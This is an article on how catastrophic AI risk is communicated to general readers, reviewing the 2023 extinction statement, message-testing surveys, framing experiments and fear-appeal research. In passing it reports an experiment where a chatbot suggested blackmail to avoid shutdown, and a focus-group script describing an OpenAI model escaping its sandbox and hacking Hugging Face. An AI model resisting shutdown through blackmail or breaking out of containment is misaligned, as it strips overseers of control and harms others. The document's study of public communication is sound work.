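# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to general readers: framing, hedging and the order of a message

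## What the writer must convey, and how researchers measure whether it worked

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity, or causes harm on a comparable scale, because people misuse it or cannot control it. Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, and campaign groups have publicly warned of it. They mostly address people who know little about the field and the journalists who pass the warning on.

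*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns on the subject, states the core claim in two sentences. It says that many experts expect AI systems far smarter and more powerful than humans to arrive soon, and that there is "a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do". But most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A warning can affect readers whether or not it is true, so the size of the danger and the effect of the message need separate study.

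### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence. It states that the world should make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

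Signers agree that reducing this risk should be a worldwide priority and that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording contains no probability, date, explanation of how AI would cause extinction, or action for anyone in particular to take. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can therefore sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 90%.

Even the statement's comparison is loose, because "alongside" refers to how much of the world's attention the risks deserve, not to how large they are. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's opening paragraph described it as "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Anyone who learned of the statement from either of these was given a claim about size that the signers had not made.

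The gaps were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the sentence was short to unite experts who share a general worry but disagree about the specific risks and the remedies. A long list of interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". An earlier open letter, in March 2023, had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few people at the leading laboratories did. According to the new statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the purpose was to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to voice.

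Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, criticized the same brevity. He argued that the lack of detail suited the laboratories because it advertised the power of their product and did not limit their future options. That is an inference about motive, and Hendrycks's account also explains the lack of detail. Whatever the motive, nobody can hold a signer to an action that the statement does not name. Meyer also objected that the statement drew attention away from harms already visible, such as propaganda and bias.

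The missing scenario is probably the more serious gap for a general reader. Roose remarked that researchers who warn of large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen", and the Center's press release did not explain it either. Most people can picture how a pandemic or a nuclear war kills, but the statement gave them almost no reason to take the risk from AI seriously beyond who had signed it.

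### From institutions to the public

Signatures of that kind suited a strategy aimed at elites. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously. By April 2026 several groups were also paying to reach the general public. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March 2023 letter, funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship trained experienced video makers, including one who made TikTok videos about romance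 novels, and required 60% of their output in those weeks to deal with AI's impact on society.

View counts are a poor guide to persuasion because they don't show how many viewers changed their minds. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown, but it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Sponsorship doesn't guarantee that even the presenter is convinced. Hank Green, the face of SciShow, leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

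### Four terms and four outcomes

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, break communication down into who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. Some vocabulary helps with the first parts of that list.

A *frame* is the aspect of a subject that a message emphasizes. The 2023 statement emphasizes extinction, but a writer could choose jobs or children instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which extinction did worst. A *hedge* is a word or clause that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "might" or "early evidence suggests". "Many experts believe" has a similar effect because it attributes the claim to other people. *Credibility* is how expert and how honest an audience thinks a source is. These two judgments can differ.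 For example, a reader may think the head of an AI company knows the technology very well and still suspect a sales pitch.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from incomplete knowledge, as opposed to chance in the world. If a coin is tossed and covered before anyone looks, it already shows heads or tails, so the remaining doubt comes only from ignorance. Van der Bles and colleagues add that if a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, and then the doubt is about one's whole picture of the situation rather than the figure of one half. Disagreement about AI catastrophe is largely of this kind, because people picture future systems differently and more knowledge would change their estimates.

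The term "effect" needs the most care because people use it for at least four things: a reader may come to believe the risk is likely, trust the source, support a policy, or take action. None of these guarantees the others. Someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable can still want regulation, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

People can agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority without thinking extinction is likely. At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience whether they agreed with the 2023 statement. They separately asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the statement and 57% put the probability at 40% or higher,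 so at least 36% of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority while rating it below 40%. Similarly, a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement doesn't show how many of them expected a disaster.

Climate research provides the largest demonstration that one outcome cannot stand in for another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a literary passage. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Stirring negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information online by 12.1%. To measure action, the study offered participants a tedious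 number-screening task in which each page they finished led to a real tree being planted. No intervention increased the planting, and several reduced it, including the one that stirred negative emotions. This may be partly because those interventions took longest; after the researchers adjusted for time, five others did raise planting. The lesson about outcomes applies to AI too, though the particular rankings may not, because opinions about AI are newer and there is no equivalent of planting a tree.

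A smaller study suggests the same for AI. Johanna, an Oxford master's student who posted the results online under a first name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article on AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture, or none. The frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a pause in AI development the most, but it was rated less credible. All three articles increased support for a regulatory agency, and their effects did not differ significantly. Because the study used only one article per emotion, some other feature of the texts could explain the differences, and Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution.

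### Two ways of testing a message

Johanna's study is a *randomised message experiment*. Researchers assign readers to different texts at random, then compare the groups' answers. Because only chance decides who reads which text, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. If the texts differ in only one respect, the experiment isolates the effect of that choice.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views. American volunteers read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI in one of two versions. One version used human terms, such as models that "think" and "make decisions". For the other, the researchers edited out such language but kept the substance. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers calculated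 the difference between the two groups' average changes. On nearly every question, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference.

A further 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about severe dangers from AI. For this group, Hou and colleagues only compared answers from before and after the reading. Readers became much less positive about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if a real shift had occurred than if none had. They also lost some confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is central to the catastrophic claim. A text can apparently make readers more negative about AI in general without clearly changing the specific belief its writer cares about.

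The "Doomsday" result is weaker than the wording result in one respect. Everyone answered one set of questions on safety testing in the first survey and a different set in the second, so part of the drop could come from the change in questions. This doesn't bias the wording comparison, because both groups answered the same two sets. The study also excluded readers who failed a comprehension test, so the remaining readers were more attentive than those of most articles.

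A *before-and-after survey*, such as the Harvard study, has no comparison group. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of both the survey paper and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed both questionnaires. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered theirs. But the audience had chosen to attend, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Respondents could also guess which way the speaker hoped they would move, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling cannot remove this pressure. Without a second group that heard a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from the occasion.

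### How large is an effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The *effect size d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose readers rate their concern from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If one text's readers average 52.5 and another's average 50, d is 2.5/25, or 0.1.

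That number means nothing to most people. Kim et al. (2022) describe a way to translate it into the *probability of superiority*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the first text scores higher than a randomly chosen reader of the second. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the gap between the two readers, measured in units of that standard deviation, has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The probability is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. At d = 0.1 this is Φ(0.071), or about 53%, compared with 50% for two texts with identical effects. It is 56% at d = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8.

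An effect of d = 0.1 is nearly invisible in any one reader and hard to detect in a study. A simple comparison of two averages needs roughly 1,570 people per group to detect it four times out of five. Hou and colleagues had about 360 per group in their wording comparison. Measuring everyone twice helps, but they acknowledge that they may have missed a small effect. Such an effect could still matter across a large audience if it lasts longer than the survey. Among a million viewers, it would move about 40,000 people above the previous midpoint.

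Effects of about this size are normal when researchers compare two ways of making the same case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 1,149 studies of 30 such choices from persuasion research in general. The typical advantage of the better option was a correlation of 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2. This measures only the difference between two versions, which can be small even when both persuade strongly.

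Averages also don't show how much results vary between studies. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would plausibly fall. In 28 of the 30 cases the interval ran from negative to positive, so the option that does better on average could well do worse in the next campaign. The two exceptions were offering more evidence rather than less, and a sales technique that briefly puzzles listeners before restating the offer. Nothing suggests that the effects of warnings about AI are more predictable.

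## Extinction, jobs or children as the subject of the message

*Framing by theme* means choosing a subject for the message, such as extinction, jobs or children. "AI could take your job" and "AI could kill everyone" have different themes. Changing "could" to "will" would make either claim firmer without changing its theme.

Political scientists often model an opinion as a weighted sum, which makes the distinction more exact:

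$$\text{opinion of AI} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how good or bad a person thinks AI is in one respect, such as jobs or medicine, and $w_i$ is how much that respect counts in their overall opinion. A message's theme mainly changes the weights. Suppose a reader rates AI at −2 for jobs and +3 for medicine and gives each a weight of 0.5, for an overall opinion of +0.5. An article about layoffs might raise the weight on jobs to 0.8 and lower the weight on medicine to 0.2. The overall opinion then falls to −1, even though the ratings have not changed. A stronger claim changes $v_i$ instead, for example by convincing the reader that AI deserves −3 for jobs.

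Extinction messages usually introduce the risk as well as change how much weight readers give it, since many readers have never considered the subject. They also need their own evidence, because a writer can prove that AI destroys jobs without making it any more credible that AI could kill everyone.

### The dispute over extinction talk

The Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, argues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the extinction theme fails to mobilise people. It wrote the paper with two partner organisations. Years of publicity, including the 2023 statement, led to very few Google searches for "AI extinction". In August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed, searches about AI and suicide jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero. The paper also gives psychological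 reasons, such as people's reluctance to think about death. It concedes that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

Other critics think extinction talk gets far too much attention. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that the real threat is the harm AI already does, such as discrimination in housing and health care or wage theft by automated management. A *Nature* editorial from the same year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, criticizes extinction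 talk as a way to sell AI.

Both sets of critics could be right about different audiences. A theme that doesn't move voters can hardly dominate their attention, but it could still take up ministers' time.

A third view is that the two kinds of concern can grow together. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) connects common worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance with the fear of losing control of AI. One link is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over more of what they do.

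### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic team surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The team had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn at random from the 18. Pollsters call this method *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

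Two picks reveal a lot. If someone chooses A as best and D as worst out of A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three and D loses to the other three. That settles five of the six possible pairs, and only the order of B and C remains unknown. Over the whole survey each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked best} - \text{times picked worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

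which runs from −1 to +1. The method also stops people from rating everything highly, a common problem when surveys ask about one message at a time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also varied least in how well they did, so it mattered little which one a person saw. Weapons did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

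Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic AI risk if AI helps somebody build or use them. One catastrophic theme therefore ranked in the middle and another at the bottom, so "everyday harms beat catastrophe" is too broad a summary. People may find a threat from humans easier to believe in than one from AI itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

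The Seismic team says job messages did best because jobs, like children, involve immediate personal stakes, but its own breakdown of the results fits this explanation poorly. Job messages did especially well with people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second.

Polls from 2026 also suggest that people worry about jobs largely on behalf of others. In June, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But in a March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 79% worried about job opportunities for young people and 56% worried that they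 or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. The share worried about losing a job in the next year for any reason should be at least as high as the share worried about AI, but it was only 52%, which shows how rough such figures are. If a message can succeed without addressing a personal worry, the remoteness of extinction doesn't necessarily make it a weak subject.

### What a forced ranking leaves out

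Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so wins and losses cancel out across the 18 messages and some theme has to finish last. The scores could be identical whether all 18 messages would persuade nearly everyone to sign a petition, with those about jobs slightly ahead, or none would persuade anybody but people found the ones about jobs a little less weak.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a group that sees no message, or measurements before and after people see one. The Seismic test had neither, and offered no actual petition to sign. It is good evidence that Americans in October 2025 found these job messages more compelling than these extinction messages, but it cannot establish that extinction messages are "ineffective", as the paper calls them.

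The ranking also doesn't measure what people want after a message persuades them. Someone who signs a petition about AI and jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation and have no interest in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

### Do extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments that included a comparison group. They recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

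Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses in the studies.

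| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
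| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The theme that came last in the Seismic ranking still affects people's views. Five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The effect was small, but the texts were short.

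Distraction would make the estimates for the immediate risks negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, is the largest effect in the table and just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study did not reproduce this drop, but it wasn't an exact repeat. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one statement per category, whereas the third study's participants were all American and rated every statement.

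On balance, this is decent evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. Even after reading headlines about extinction, participants rated the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones.

The experiments provide much less evidence about ministers and editors, whom the House of Lords committee worried about most. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days and a newspaper has one front page. MaxDiff has the opposite limitation, since it makes participants choose between themes and so cannot show concern about both rising together. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

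Trends in opinion also can't show whether concern about extinction distracts people from AI's other effects. In 2025 YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. But the share of people who were very concerned about several other effects of AI rose slightly over the same months, and people may have become calmer about their own industry for reasons unrelated to extinction.

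### A full article about AI's risks

Longer texts probably influence readers more than headlines do. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans for an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of just over 400 words on AI's benefits, another read one of similar length on its risks, and a control group read nothing more. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, public safety and education. On education, for example, the benefits article promised personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write.

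On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 after the risk article and rose by 0.24 after the other. (The researchers report exactly the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

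Support for federal regulation moved much less. The risk article raised it by 0.21, and the benefits article had no detectable effect. Turning people against AI evidently does not increase their support for regulation to the same degree. The risk article also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22, which is awkward for campaigns that rely on scientists' authority.

An earlier experiment used a single sentence, which warned that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't. The two experiments differed in length, date and method as well as subject, so comparing them can't establish that everyday risks persuade better than extinction. The longer article combined several harms, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Its result is mainly useful as a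 benchmark, showing that a page of bad news about AI can move general attitudes by more than half a point out of seven.

### Should writers drop the extinction theme?

The Seismic team concludes that writers should engage the public on jobs and children instead of extinction. This follows from extinction's last place in the ranking only if people know what would move them, three messages can represent a theme, and opinion has not changed much since October 2025. It also assumes that worry about jobs leads to the policies the writer wants, and that the message's only purpose is to mobilise people.

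People's guesses about their own behaviour are a weak basis for choosing a message's subject. In the Seismic project's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So although people ranked jobs as the theme most likely to make them act, a message about jobs may lead many of them to retrain rather than take political action.

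Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero. A badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's average in the same way, and a better one might have raised it.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that a message's supporting material affects how convincing people find it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script supported the catastrophic claim with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

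For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. The groups were small, and the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction. Even so, participants responded very differently to the same theme. The incident had not yet happened when the Seismic team ran its tests in 2025, so they could not have included it.

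Public opinion has also shifted, though unevenly. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

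YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A new message test would need to report results for these groups separately, because an average could hide that a theme works well for one group and poorly for the other.

The best recent evidence for the Seismic position comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, only about 2% expected extinction and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all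 voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to do very little to make it a political priority.

Worry about jobs doesn't seem to make AI a priority for voters either. In early 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's surveys, despite widespread concern about young people's work. It had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, so it may still climb. Jain thinks AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, which would apply to unemployment as much as to extinction.

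Even if job messages do mobilise people, it matters what those people then demand. Blue Rose pooled survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI and the economy raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, plus guaranteed health care and housing, all paid for by the companies that profit from AI. None of these measures would make an AI system safer. The script also opens with the claim that AI is "projected" to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so a job message can be as speculative as one about extinction.

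The Seismic team replies that rules against everyday harms can also help against catastrophic risks. To protect teenagers from chatbots, for example, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. The team compares this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda. It admits that governments could stop at age limits for chatbots.

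The spillover argument seems plausible for children, because a regulator that can test a chatbot for harm to teenagers has some of the staff and legal powers it needs to test for worse things. It is much harder to see how a job guarantee would lead to such testing. If spillover is the goal, children may be the better subject even though jobs ranked higher.

People also appear to back safety rules without believing in catastrophe. Participants in the first round of Engagious' sessions supported all six policies presented to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of Americans supported the standards without that concern. A campaign for such rules can probably leave out extinction,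 but a campaign to halt the development of superintelligence probably needs it, since a reader who fears only for jobs has little reason to want such a drastic step.

Readers separate these themes less than a message test does. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder, who came across extinction warnings on social media while walking home from her children's elementary school and stopped in the street. She understood the message about extinction as one about children. Each message in the Seismic test covered only one theme, so the test can't show how well a combination would do.

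Some advocates aim to inform the public, not only to mobilise it. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes the race to build superintelligence, launched an advertising campaign about extinction. Its chief executive said that the public had never agreed to the risks and that the campaign would let people "see what they're being signed up for". If the aim is to inform people of a danger, a low score for persuasiveness is a reason to explain the danger better rather than to keep quiet about it. Talking only about jobs also raises a question of honesty for an organisation that fears extinction, because it conceals the organisation's main reason for speaking. None of these studies measured how audiences react when they find out.

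That defence applies only to messages that inform. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, criticised MIRI's video for never defining superintelligence or explaining why it would threaten anyone. Most viewers already agree that human extinction would be bad, but they lack a reason to connect it with AI. An advertisement that doesn't give them one could fail with any audience.

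## Whether frightening messages make people turn away

A message can explain the danger of extinction well and still fail if it frightens people so much that they stop listening. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Health campaigns that use fear appeals usually also recommend a response, such as a vaccine or a cancer test. *Efficacy* is the audience's belief that the response would work (*response efficacy*, as in "the vaccine prevents tetanus") and that they can carry it out (*self-efficacy*, as in "I can get to the clinic").

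The worry about frightening people too much goes back at least to 1953, when Janis and Feshbach described *defensive avoidance*. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, this means forgetting an upsetting message, losing interest in its subject or playing down the threat.

The later *extended parallel process model* tries to predict when frightening messages make people turn away. In this model, readers first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If so, they judge whether the proposed response is workable. If it seems workable, they deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If it doesn't, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message exaggerates. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* uses the standard terms for these two reactions, "danger control" and "fear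 control". If the model is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone should also offer a workable response, which the 2023 statement did not.

### Evidence from health campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score per sample. On average, the frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by d = 0.29. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

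| Type of fear appeal | Samples | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time act | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated act | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

These averages support only a mild version of the model. Fear appeals had larger effects when they included efficacy statements, but they also worked without them, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type that backfired on average. However, effects varied across samples far more than chance would produce, and some were strongly negative.

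The studies with efficacy statements may also have differed from the others in other ways. Experiments that varied efficacy directly are better evidence, and most of those in the collection had similar results. In Wong and Cappella (2009), which used messages that mentioned death, the frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) but a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81). However, a later meta-analysis found that fear appeals did no better when they included self-efficacy information, so telling people that they can act may matter less than convincing them that the action works.

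There is much less evidence about how frightening messages affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

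Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence on fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that opponents think these messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The pooled results make that view hard to defend for effects on attitudes and intentions, but it remains more plausible for effects on behaviour.

### Three arguments that extinction is different

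The Seismic team thinks extinction messages face special obstacles. Its argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has three premises:

1. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, so most will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.
3. People struggle to engage with anything they cannot relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

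The team concludes that writers cannot effectively engage the public on extinction. All three premises for this conclusion come from general psychology. Extinction ranked last in the team's own message test, but the test didn't measure whether any of the premises explained that result.

#### Reminders of death

The first premise comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that awareness of death causes anxiety, and that people relieve it by defending their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The theory once looked secure. A 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect of thinking about death at d = 0.82, and *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) covers at least 643 studies of such effects.

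Large replications have failed to find the effect. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed detailed advice from the original researchers and other experts, and the rest worked from the published method. Neither group found the effect. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Bayesian Spectacles) describes a reanalysis under many different assumptions, and most versions gave evidence against the effect.

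Smaller projects had similar results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled their own failed replications and found an average effect not significantly different from zero.

The effect may still occur. The 21 laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at that time. Klein and colleagues accept that political conditions may matter. But the theory is no longer a well-established principle, though the Seismic team presents it as one.

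There is also evidence against the claim that people push death out of their minds. Terror management researchers often found effects only after a delay, and explained this by assuming that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025) tested how readily such thoughts came to mind in 3,447 people in 11 countries. Reminders of death did make people think about death, but the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this contradicts the suppression account.

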